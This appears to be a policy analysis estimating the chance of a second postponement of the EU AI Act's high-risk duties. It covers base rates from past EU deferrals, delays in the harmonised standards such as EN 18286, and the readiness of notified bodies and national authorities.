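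In February 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the EU's directives on sustainability reporting (CSRD) and due diligence (CSDDD) and, in a separate bill, to delay them in the meantime. The delay became law on 16 April, seven weeks after the proposal, as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025). Companies that had not yet started reporting got two more years, according to Eye on ESG's *EU delays CSRD and CSDDD implementation with stop the clock directive* (2025). The largest companies got one more year, until 26 July 2028, before their due diligence duties began, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Council reaches negotiating position on “Stop-the-clock” directive* (2025). Legislators wanted to spare companies "unnecessary and avoidable costs" while the reporting rules were changing, according to a recital reproduced by EU Monitor.

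The simplification itself followed in February 2026, in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026). Legislators simplified both the due diligence and the reporting duties but deferred only due diligence again. The new date is 26 July 2029, a year later than before, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*. The first financial year that companies must report on is still 2027, as the timetable in HSF Kramer's *Omnibus I update* shows.

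**Battery due diligence.** The EU's battery regulation requires larger companies to check their cobalt, lithium, nickel and graphite supply chains. In July 2025, legislators postponed the start of this requirement from 18 August 2025 to 18 August 2027 because too few organisations were available to verify companies' checks and official guidance was late.

The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) and its companion regulation govern trading in shares, bonds and derivatives. In 2016 the EU deferred their start from 3 January 2017 to 3 January 2018 because supervisors and firms could not build the necessary data systems in time. Both started on the new date.

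In the table, "open" means that the new date still lies ahead and the EU could yet move it.

| Law | First postponement | Second postponement | Months | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II | January 2017 to January 2018 | None | 12 | Data systems not ready |
| Medical devices | May 2020 to May 2021 | Transition only, from May 2024 to December 2027 or 2028 | 12, then 43 or 55 | Pandemic, then lack of capacity |
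| Wireless device cybersecurity | August 2024 to August 2025 | None | 12 | Late standards |
| Deforestation | December 2024 to December 2025 | To December 2026 | 12, then 12 | Lack of preparation, then IT systems and burden on small firms |
| Due diligence (CSDDD) | July 2027 to July 2028 | To July 2029 | 12, then 12 | Simplification |
| Sustainability reporting (CSRD) | Two financial years later, to 2027 or 2028 | Open until January 2027 | 24 | Simplification |
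| Battery due diligence | August 2025 to August 2027 | Open until August 2027 | 24 | Too few verifiers, late guidance |
| Chemical labels | July 2026 or January 2027 to January 2028 | Open until January 2028 | 18 or 12 | Cost, simplification |
| Laboratory tests (transition only) | To May 2025, 2026 or 2027 | To December 2027, 2028 or 2029 | 12 to 60, then 31 | Pandemic, then lack of capacity |
| Biocides review (transition only) | May 2010 to May 2014 | To December 2024 | 48, then 127 | Authorities behind schedule |

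### How often the EU postponed a law again

The simplest estimate would divide the number of laws that the EU postponed again by the number it had postponed once. With so few laws, this can give absurd results. For example, if the EU had postponed two laws and then postponed neither again, the estimated chance of another postponement would be zero.

A formula from the 18th century, the rule of succession, avoids this:

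probability = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

In this formula, n is the number of laws that the EU postponed at least once, and s is the number of those that it postponed again. Adding 1 to s and 2 to n has the same effect as including two imaginary laws, one that the EU postponed again and one that it did not. The formula gives 50% when there are no real cases, and the imaginary laws affect the estimate less as the number of real cases grows.

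The EU postponed five of the ten laws in the table a second time: those on medical devices, laboratory tests, biocides, deforestation and due diligence. The formula gives (5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 50%.

That figure is too high for a forecast about application dates, because three of the five second postponements were transition extensions. Excluding those removes laboratory tests and biocides from the list. Medical devices stay on it but now count as postponed only once, because the EU deferred their application date in 2020 and then kept the new one. The EU deferred two of the remaining eight laws a second time, which lowers the probability to 30%.

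The other large choice is how to treat the three open cases. Counting them as laws that held makes second deferrals look too rare, since the EU may still defer them again. Leaving them out makes second deferrals look too common, because a second deferral counts as soon as it becomes law, while a law counts as having held only once its new date arrives. The second deferral of due diligence, for example, counted more than two years before the duties were due to start.

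A compromise is to weight each open case by the share of time between the first deferral and the new start date that has already passed without a second postponement. By 5 December 2026, that share was about 96% for sustainability reporting, 66% for batteries and 47% for chemical labels. Together they count as 2.09 laws that were not postponed again. Adding the five finished cases gives n = 7.09.

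| Laws counted | s | n | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5 | 10 | 6 / 12 | 50% |
| All ten, with related laws merged | 4 | 8 | 5 / 10 | 50% |
| All ten, minus open cases | 5 | 7 | 6 / 9 | 67% |
| Deferrals only | 2 | 8 | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Deferrals only, with related laws merged | 2 | 7 | 3 / 9 | 33% |
| Deferrals only, minus open cases | 2 | 5 | 3 / 7 | 43% |
| Deferrals only, with open cases counted in part | 2 | 7.09 | 3 / 9.09 | 33% |

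In the merged counts, the two medical laws are one case and the two sustainability laws are another. A merged case counts as postponed again if either of its laws was postponed again.

The results run from 30% to 67%, but the counts limited to deferrals stay between 30% and 43%. The last row is the best starting point for the AI Act because it matches the narrow definition of delay and uses what is known about the open cases. Its estimate is probably a little low. The EU sometimes acts at the last moment, so the time that has passed without a second deferral is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. The European Parliament warned in *Deforestation law* (2025) that the old deforestation deadline would apply unless the new law appeared in the Official Journal before the end of the year, and the law appeared on 23 December.

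The reasons in the table suggest why some laws kept their new dates and others didn't. The first deferrals of MiFID II and the wireless rules allowed time for a specific piece of work, which was far enough along by the new date. The IT systems for the deforestation law still needed improvement. The due diligence law had no such technical problem, but legislators deferred it again while rewriting it. Both second deferrals came in laws that also made the duties lighter, so a bill to simplify the AI Act would be a more natural place for new dates than a bill about dates alone. With only five finished cases, though, this pattern may not hold for the next law.

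### How long the postponements lasted

The eight laws in the strict count supply ten deferrals, eight first ones and two second ones. If the chemical labels count once, at their longer delay of 18 months, the lengths are:

- 12 months: seven deferrals
- 18 months: one deferral
- 24 months: two deferrals

The median postponement in the past cases was 12 months. The middle half lasted between 12 and 18 months, and none was shorter than a year. A second postponement of 12 months would move the AI Act's dates to 2 December 2028 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2029 for Annex I systems.

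Transition extensions were much longer. Counting these, the second postponements in the five cases lasted 12, 12, 31, 43 and 127 months (using the shorter of the two extensions for medical devices), and their median was 31 months. These lengths are a poor guide to the AI Act because it already exempts most older systems.

A second postponement could last more than 12 months. Both second deferrals of 12 months followed first deferrals of the same length, so they may only show that legislators reuse the first length, and the first deferral of the Annex III duties was 16 months. Legislators can also agree to longer delays than the Commission proposes. In November 2026, negotiators from Parliament and Council lengthened a proposed delay to methane rules for fuel importers to two years, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026).

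### How far the objections move the figure

The list is not a complete record of EU deferrals, and it includes some laws because they are known for their delays. Leaving out the GDPR and other laws that started on time doesn't bias the estimate, since the AI Act has already been deferred once. But the list may overrepresent laws that were deferred twice, because both deferrals make news, while a law that is deferred once and then applied, like MiFID II, is easily forgotten. If the list misses three laws that were deferred only once, the estimate falls from 33% to 3 / 12.09, or 25%. If it misses five, the estimate falls to 21%.

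A change in EU politics pushes the figure the other way. Five of the eight first deferrals became law in the year from December 2024. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts ‘Stop the clock’ directive* (2025) calls the delay to the sustainability rules "the very first omnibus text under this mandate", and several more omnibus laws have followed, including the one that deferred the AI Act. Parliament approved the methane delay on 26 November 2026 by 341 votes to 224. That delay is not on the list because it still needs formal endorsement, but Euronews' *EU delays methane rules in latest retreat from Green Deal* (2026) treats it as another step in the same direction.

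To allow for this, one can drop MiFID II and medical devices, whose new dates fell in 2018 and 2021. That leaves two second deferrals among 5.09 laws, and the probability rises to 3 / 7.09, or 42%. It doesn't rise further because the wireless rules started on their new date in August 2025, well after the simplification programme had begun, and because legislators didn't move the start of sustainability reporting when they could easily have done so.

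The small sample is a more serious problem, although it does not bias the figure in either direction. Adding one more law that the EU deferred again would raise the estimate from 33% to 40%, and adding one that it did not defer again would lower it to 30%. If, as the formula assumes, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases, there is now a 90% chance that the true rate is between about 11% and 60%.

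Even that range is too narrow, because the cases are not independent. One directive deferred both sustainability laws, and the same Commission, Parliament and Council made most of the recent decisions. If these institutions tire of postponements, several open cases will probably keep their current dates, though a recession may lead them to postpone several again. Counting the two sustainability laws as one case and each other open case as a partial case gives 3 / 8.13, or 37%. If dependence instead halves the information in the whole list, the list counts as one second deferral among 3.5 laws. The estimate is then 2 / 5.5, or 36%, and the 90% range widens to roughly 9% to 70%.

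| Adjustment to the 33% estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Three to five overlooked laws that held | 21% to 25% |
| Only laws whose new dates fall in 2025 or later | 42% |
| One more law in the sample | 30% or 40% |
| Dependence between cases | 36% to 37%, with a wider range |

The adjustments for overlooked laws and for recent politics roughly cancel out, so a third remains a reasonable base rate. But it is uncertain enough that good evidence about the AI Act itself should outweigh it. Cantarelli and colleagues describe several studies that used a reference class for a first estimate, then revised it with information about the particular project. In one simulation study, the combined forecast had a smaller error than either the reference class or the project model alone.

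## Whether the technical standards will be ready

Legislators agreed to the first deferral partly because harmonised standards were late. By late October 2026 the Commission had cited one AI standard in the Official Journal, EN 18286 on quality management, 349 days after the draft went out for public comment. If the other standards take as long, those for three more of the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards would be cited about seven months before the Annex III duties begin on 2 December 2027, and those for a fifth area about four months before. The rest, including the one on datasets, would probably be cited after that date but before the Annex I duties begin on 2 August 2028.

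### From request to citation

The European Commission's *General FAQ* and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes for people following the work, describe most of the procedure:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that names the legal requirements the standards must cover.
2. Experts write a draft. For AI they do this in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.
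3. The Commission assesses the draft against the Act.
4. The national standards bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone in their countries can comment.
5. The committee works through the comments and revises the text.
6. The national bodies take a formal vote.
7. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
8. The Commission reviews the published text and, if it is satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal. Only then do companies that follow it get the presumption of conformity.

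JTC 21 is unusually large. Hundreds of experts from 35 countries take part, according to Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*. The committee's secretariat says the work is difficult partly because many of them had never drafted a standard before, the subject is complex, and consensus takes time. In November 2025, Commission officials told the committee that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise.

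The Commission can also send a draft back. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it describes a review of all the drafts in February 2025. About a dozen officials found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Later that year the Commission asked for so many improvements to the cybersecurity draft that it had to be rewritten.

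### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, according to Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The AI Act was not yet law, so the experts began work on requirements that could still change. In April 2025, ETUC reported that drafts should go to public enquiry one after another over the summer, but the first did not go until 30 October.

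In June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a new one, C(2025) 3871. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives the new deadline as August 2025, but *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides by the committee's secretariat that the Council of the EU circulated, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible, because a deadline two months away would have made little sense when no draft had reached enquiry, and because the request expires on 28 February 2027, six months after August 2026.

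The disagreement matters only for EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in July 2026. They missed both dates for all the other standards.

In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. On 30 September they paused new projects outside the Commission's request, as ETUC reported in November. Two weeks later they took more controversial steps, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of its experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well, in which case the committee would leave any comments from the enquiry for the next edition. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

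Smith describes heated arguments among the experts over working methods, participation and governance. A small group can write faster than a committee of hundreds, but the experts outside it have less influence on the text. Without a vote, the national bodies also lose their last chance to reject the text. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry.

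Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of the standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented. The Commission pointed to a survey in which more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

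This dispute could affect the standards even after they are cited. Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### How long the first standard took

EN 18286 describes the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have, meaning their procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring AI systems. It is the only AI Act standard known to have completed every step from enquiry to citation. The dates below come from two versions of CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2025) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and from ETUC and Digital Policy Alert (2026).

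| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Public enquiry opened | 30 October 2025 | – |
| Public enquiry closed | 22 January 2026 | 84 |
| Formal vote closed | 11 June 2026 | 140 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard | 12 July 2026 | 31 |
| Official Journal cited it | 14 October 2026 | 94 |
| **Total** | | **349** |

The national bodies held the formal vote, although the October decision might have let them skip it. The standard was still published before the catalogue's forecast date of 31 January 2027. The Commission was also quick, citing the standard in about three months, compared with five and a half for the wireless-device standards.

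### Where the other standards stand

In December 2025 the committee had a new calendar with strict deadlines for resolving comments. The table compares the plans ETUC reported that month with the latest known stage of each draft.

| Area | Draft | Plan in December 2025 | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Resolve comments by end of January 2026 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 |
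| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Finish draft by mid-December | Sent to enquiry in May 2026; German comment period closed 11 November |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Enquiry ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | German comment period ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | In development, July 2026 |
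| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry by February 2026 | In development, July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft by early 2026 | In development, August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft by early 2026 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | No general draft in a July 2026 list of major projects |

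The enquiry dates for cybersecurity come from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), those for risk management from CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and those for logging from ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry. DIN, the German standards body, gives the German dates on its pages *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the drafts still in development, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the later date for datasets.

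The plans failed within a few months of being made. In December 2025, a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the committee later split it into three. The logging part went to enquiry four months late and the human oversight part more than six months late. The split did allow the logging part to go ahead without the others.

Standards work on accuracy and robustness is harder to trace. The two topics had their own draft in December, but by July the transparency standard was using that draft's number. A general draft may still exist, because the Luxembourg list covers only 17 of the committee's 35 current projects. The list does include a standard for evaluating computer vision, but that would not help the maker of a tool that sorts job applicants' CVs.

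CEN and CENELEC had published only EN 18286 by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Drafts that were in development in the summer may have since reached the enquiry stage, but CEN and CENELEC will almost certainly miss their end-of-year target for most of the other standards.

### When the remaining standards could arrive

The simplest projection adds 349 days to the start of each enquiry. The slower projection assumes that resolving comments and voting takes 280 days, twice as long as for EN 18286, and that citation takes about 167 days, as it did for the wireless-device standards. Adding 84 days for the enquiry and 31 for adoption brings the total to 562 days.

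The table assumes two starting dates. The risk management draft is dated May 2026, so the table uses 31 May. For the four drafts still in development, it uses 1 January 2027. It omits accuracy and robustness because no draft is known. Negative numbers mean the citation would come after the duties begin.

| Standard | Enquiry opened | Cited after 349 days | Months before 2 December 2027 | Cited after 562 days | Months before 2 December 2027 |
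|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | 21 April 2027 | 7.4 | 20 November 2027 | 0.4 |
| Logging | 28 May 2026 | 12 May 2027 | 6.7 | 11 December 2027 | −0.3 |
| Risk management | 31 May 2026 (assumed) | 15 May 2027 | 6.6 | 14 December 2027 | −0.4 |
| Human oversight | 7 August 2026 | 22 July 2027 | 4.4 | 20 February 2028 | −2.6 |
| Transparency, datasets, bias, conformity assessment | 1 January 2027 (assumed) | 16 December 2027 | −0.5 | 16 July 2028 | −7.5 |

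The date for human oversight may be about a week too late, because it is the date the German comment period began. For cybersecurity, that period began eight days after the European enquiry did, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Companies also need time to apply a standard once it is available. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have given Annex III providers six months, the same as makers of wireless devices had. To give companies six months before December 2027 at the faster pace, a draft had to enter enquiry by 18 June 2026. The drafts on cybersecurity, logging and risk management met that deadline. Any draft that enters enquiry after 18 December 2026 will be cited only after the duties begin, unless it moves faster than EN 18286.

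The outlook for August 2028 is much better. At the faster pace, companies would have a year or more to use the first four standards in the table and seven and a half months to use the rest. At the slower pace, the last group would arrive 17 days before the Annex I duties begin. Late standards are therefore a much stronger reason to move the 2027 date than the 2028 one, although many Annex I products also need a notified body, which is a separate problem.

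### Is EN 18286 a fair guide to the others?

One completed standard is a weak basis for a projection, and this one was probably easier to write than most. It covers how a company organises its work, a subject on which standards bodies have decades of experience. Its draft has annexes that match its clauses to those of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The drafters could use ISO/IEC 42001 as a model, though they could not adopt it unchanged because the Commission had ruled that its concept of risk and its purpose differed from the Act's.

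Standards on bias or accuracy have to specify what a company should measure and how. The Commission's checklist for assessing standards calls for reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. That is difficult where, as Smith has pointed out, no established practice exists.

The drafts' earlier delays suggest the same. Each enquiry started after its due date in the catalogue, by 50 days for EN 18286, 253 days for the cybersecurity draft and 470 days for the logging draft.

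Some of the standards also depend on others. The draft of EN 18286 did not require companies to follow any other standard, but the logging draft in CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) relies on three others for some of its requirements: EN 18286, the risk management draft and an international standard on logging. The international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026), but the risk management standard had only just gone to enquiry. If the risk management standard is delayed, the logging standard could be too.

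The standards may also move faster. If a draft does well in its enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can skip the vote and deal with the comments later, which could remove much of the 140 days that EN 18286 spent between enquiry and vote. The enquiry on the logging standard lasted 60 days instead of 84. However, the Commission may take longer to assess a standard published with known faults, or may cite it with restrictions.

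The German comment periods give a rough check on the table's date of 15 May 2027 for the risk management standard. The comment period for EN 18286 closed on 20 April 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the standard was cited 177 days later. Adding 177 days to 11 November 2026, the closing date for the risk management standard, gives 7 May 2027. Both estimates assume the pace of EN 18286, so this is not independent evidence, but it suggests that the long German comment period has not yet put the risk management standard behind that pace.

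The cybersecurity standard will soon provide a more informative test. If it keeps pace with EN 18286, the national bodies will finish voting on it around 17 December 2026, and CEN and CENELEC will adopt it around 17 January 2027. If it has still not gone to a vote in March 2027, the slower projection will be the better guide.

The pace of EN 18286 is therefore a reasonable estimate for drafts that have already been through enquiry, but an optimistic one for the drafts on datasets and bias. Both still needed a text that the Commission would accept, and in December 2025 the datasets group was asking for more contributions.

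### What the Commission can do without standards

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It can do so if CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline in its request, or if their standards do not meet the request or do not protect fundamental rights well enough. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period.

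CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline for most of the standards, whichever date is correct. But if a draft standard is a few months from citation, the Commission would find it hard to justify common specifications by arguing that no standard is expected. Common specifications are a more realistic option for datasets, bias, and accuracy and robustness, though they would also be hardest to write for those subjects.

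The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage", but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that it found inadequate. The Commission might not be free to copy their drafts, because CEN and CENELEC hold the rights to exploit the experts' contributions. If it waits until mid-2027 to find out whether a standard is adequate, it will have only a few months to write, consult on and adopt a replacement before the Annex III duties begin.

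The Commission said that it could instead fill the gaps with guidance. Guidance is easier to issue, but it gives no presumption of conformity, and the Commission has been late with guidance too. It postponed its guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk, which companies were expecting by 2 February 2026. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* describes this as a second missed deadline. On 19 May the Commission opened a five-week consultation on a draft, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

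The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI were more than three months late. They help a company work out whether the high-risk duties apply to it, which it needs to know before it can use any of the standards. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission gives examples for areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, but warns that they are not exhaustive. A company with an unusual product may still have to decide for itself whether the duties apply.

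### Can the duties start without standards?

Providers can legally comply with the Act without the standards, because standards are voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out that a provider can interpret the Act with the help of lawyers, books or an industry group's advice. Such advice may arrive sooner or suit a particular product better. Annex III providers, except makers of biometric systems, can also assess themselves without a standard.

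Companies can also start work before a standard is cited. DIN sells drafts of the AI standards for about €105 to €173 each. A company that follows a draft will probably have done much of what the final text requires, though it takes the risk that the text will change.

A company with no cited standard to follow cannot rely on the presumption of conformity, under which an authority has to show that a system breaks the rules. The company must instead show that its own reading of words such as "appropriate" is good enough. A large company can afford that work more easily than a start-up, so missing standards give anyone lobbying for small firms an effective argument.

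Legislators deferred the duties in 2026 even though the standards are voluntary, but the Official Journal had not yet cited any of them. By autumn 2027 it will probably have cited four or five, so companies will have a weaker case for postponing all the Annex III duties. They will complain about particular gaps instead. The maker of a CV-sorting tool, for instance, may have standards for managing risks, keeping logs and securing its system, but none for checking whether its training data is biased.

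## Whether assessment bodies and national authorities will be ready

If the standard on training data is late, the maker of a CV-sorting tool can still assess its own product, but a company selling face-recognition software would need a notified body. Makers of AI medical devices usually need one whether or not the standard is late. In mid-2026, the notified bodies for medical devices did not expect to be able to begin the approval process under the AI Act until early 2027. A shortage of approved bodies would affect few of the systems whose duties begin in December 2027, but many of those whose duties begin in August 2028.

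### How late standards add to the work of notified bodies

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) at Germany's national accreditation body, maps the assessment procedures for each type of high-risk system. The table combines their analysis with the Omnibus amendments.

| System | If standards cover all the requirements | If standards are missing or incomplete |
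|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, exams and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Provider assesses itself | Provider assesses itself |
| Biometric systems | Provider may assess itself | Notified body |
| Annex I products whose own law lets makers use standards instead of a notified body | Maker may assess itself | Notified body |
| Annex I products that always need a notified body, including most AI medical devices | Notified body | Notified body, with a harder assessment |

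Late standards therefore give notified bodies more files and more work on each one. An assessor who cannot check a product against a standard has to judge whether the manufacturer's own methods are good enough.

This effect will probably appear first in biometric systems. Even if the remaining standards move as fast as EN 18286 did, those on datasets and bias will arrive about two weeks after the Annex III duties begin. Unless the Commission writes common specifications, makers of new face-recognition systems will then have no complete set of standards to follow, and will need a notified body. But Jacobs and colleagues note that a public supervisor takes the place of the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities use.

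Medical devices are likely to produce much of the demand for assessments in August 2028. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the vast majority of AI-enabled devices and laboratory tests need assessment by a notified body under device law, and so count as high-risk. The Omnibus reduced demand from other sectors by moving machinery out and exempting products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of the radio spectrum.

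### How a testing firm becomes an AI Act notified body

A firm that already certifies pacemakers or lifts does not automatically qualify as a notified body under the AI Act. The normal route has six steps:

1. The member state names a notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies.
2. The firm applies to that authority and lists the kinds of AI it wants to assess, using a set of codes. An X-ray tool, for example, would involve one code for medical devices and another for machine learning on images.
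3. The firm proves its competence, preferably with an accreditation certificate. For the AI Act's own assessment procedure, accreditation bodies recommend a standard for organisations that certify products, EN ISO/IEC 17065. A firm without a certificate must supply other documentary evidence, under the rules that Springlex reproduces.
4. If the firm meets the requirements, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic tool, as DATUREX's *Art. 30 AI Act* sets out.
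5. The Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the firm has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relied on other evidence. If nobody objects, the firm can start work.
6. The Commission gives the firm an identification number and adds it to a public list, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 35*.

The objection period is short, so how long approval takes will depend on the first three steps. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Notification*, a page by the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, but they have produced little so far. In March 2026 the German medical technology association BVMed (2026) wrote in *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* that the availability of notified bodies authorised under the Act was still "pending". After the Omnibus deal in May, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical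 devices, expected designation to begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. If so, no notified body for medical devices will complete the normal route before then.

### Which governments have named their authorities

By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Market surveillance authorities investigate AI systems and act against those that break the rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, recorded each government's progress as of 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

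| Status on 17 June 2026 | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or plans announced or before parliament | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

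Governments in the middle group were at very different stages. Spain had set up a dedicated AI supervisor in 2023 but had only proposed a notifying authority. Poland's lower house had passed the necessary law six days before the count. Portugal had announced who would police the market but had not identified a notifying authority.

A missing national law does not always stop a country from preparing to approve notified bodies. Germany's bill was still before parliament, but the Bundesnetzagentur says the authorities that already approve notified bodies for medical devices, radio equipment and other products will also do so for AI, unless the government or parliament decides otherwise.

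Late notifying authorities are a better predictor of a deferral than late market surveillance authorities. Without a notifying authority, notified bodies cannot get approval, so companies that want to comply cannot get a certificate and have reason to press for a delay. Companies have little reason to complain about a missing market surveillance authority, as was the case with the GDPR and the Data Act.

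### What the Omnibus did to speed up approval

The legislators tried to shorten the process. A firm approved under several product laws now has to apply only once under the AI Act and can reuse the documents from its earlier approvals. It can also combine its AI Act application with one under a product law and go through a single assessment. BSI (2026), a certification company and notified body, wrote that this could shorten the process and help capacity grow faster.

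But the combined procedure is available only where the product law also provides for it. If the medical device rules don't, a body that assesses medical devices has to use the ordinary procedure, even though its authority already knows the body well.

The most useful shortcut may be the amended Article 43(3), which temporarily allows notified bodies for Annex I products to assess the AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided their authority has already checked their independence and AI expertise. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. *Simplification* (BVMed, 2025) reported that almost all of the 51 notified bodies for medical devices at the time were authorised to assess medical software. Many of them may therefore be able to use this permission.

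It is unclear how long the permission lasts. According to recital 18, it lasts "18 months from 27 July 2026", so it would end in late January 2028, six months before the Annex I duties begin. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the permission.

If a body applies in January 2028 and is still waiting for an answer that August, it can keep certifying AI medical devices only if its permission continues until the authority decides. The article is binding and the recital is not, which favours the view that the permission continues, but a body might hesitate to issue certificates that a court could later reject. The Commission could reduce the doubt with guidance, and legislators could remove it by changing one sentence, without moving the application date.

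The Omnibus also made the assessments more demanding. The amended article explicitly requires an assessment of the manufacturer's quality management system for AI, although manufacturers can make this part of the system they already have under product law.

### Too many assessors, but too few approvals

In October 2025, Team-NB, which represents notified bodies, told the Commission in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025) that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the AI Act. But in a May 2026 press release, Team-NB (2026) said its members had "too many resources" because manufacturers were suspending applications and postponing assessments.

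An assessment body can have idle assessors and still lack permission to use them on AI. Those assessors can help when the Annex I duties begin in August 2028 only if they are still employed then. Team-NB expects the decline in work to continue until the vote on the new device rules, and says some bodies may have to close. Training a replacement takes 12 to 18 months, so anyone hired after August 2027 will not be ready in time.

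Team-NB has an interest in these warnings because its members earn fees from certification. In its October 2025 letter, it also asked for rules to cover the cost of incomplete files and repeated tests. But the small number of AI applications supports its concern about costs. Its 41 surveyed members received 86 applications for AI devices under the Medical Device Regulation in 2025, or about two each. A small body may decide that so few applications do not justify another approval and more specialist staff.

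The number of approved bodies is also a crude measure of capacity because they vary widely in size. By Team-NB's count, only eight of the 41 had issued 300 or more certificates under the two device regulations, and the median was 68. Approving the largest eight would add far more capacity than approving the smallest 20.

### How long a queue could last

A simple calculation shows how a backlog of AI medical devices might develop after 2 August 2028:

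months to clear = 12 × backlog / (bodies × files finished per body per year − new files per year)

All four inputs below are assumptions, but the 2025 figures give a rough idea of their size:

- **Approved bodies: 30 (assumed).** There were 53 device bodies in February 2026.
- **Files finished per body per year: 5 (assumed).** Team-NB's 41 members issued 175 certificates for AI devices in 2025, or 4.3 each.
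- **New files per year: 100 (assumed).** The members received 86 in 2025, about half as many as in 2024.
- **Backlog on 2 August 2028: 100 files (assumed).** This is one year of new files.

The 30 bodies would finish 150 files a year. Of these, 100 would be new files and 50 would come from the backlog, which would take 24 months to clear. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time by 20%.

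| Input | Worse case | Months to clear | Better case | Months to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved bodies | 24 | 60 | 36 | 15 |
| Files finished per body per year | 4 | 60 | 6 | 15 |
| New files per year | 120 | 40 | 80 | 17 |
| Backlog | 120 | 29 | 80 | 19 |

The number of bodies and their pace have the largest effect, because a small change in total capacity greatly changes how much is left for the backlog after new files. The size of the starting backlog has the least effect. With only 20 approved bodies, new files would use all the capacity and the queue would never shrink.

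The two most important inputs are the number of assessment bodies and how many files each finishes a year. The number of bodies is harder to predict. It could be close to zero if governments are slow and the temporary permission ends, or around 50 if nearly every device body qualifies. Each body will probably finish more than 5 files a year, because that figure is from 2025, when assessors were short of work. If 30 bodies each finished 10 files a year, they would clear the backlog in six months.

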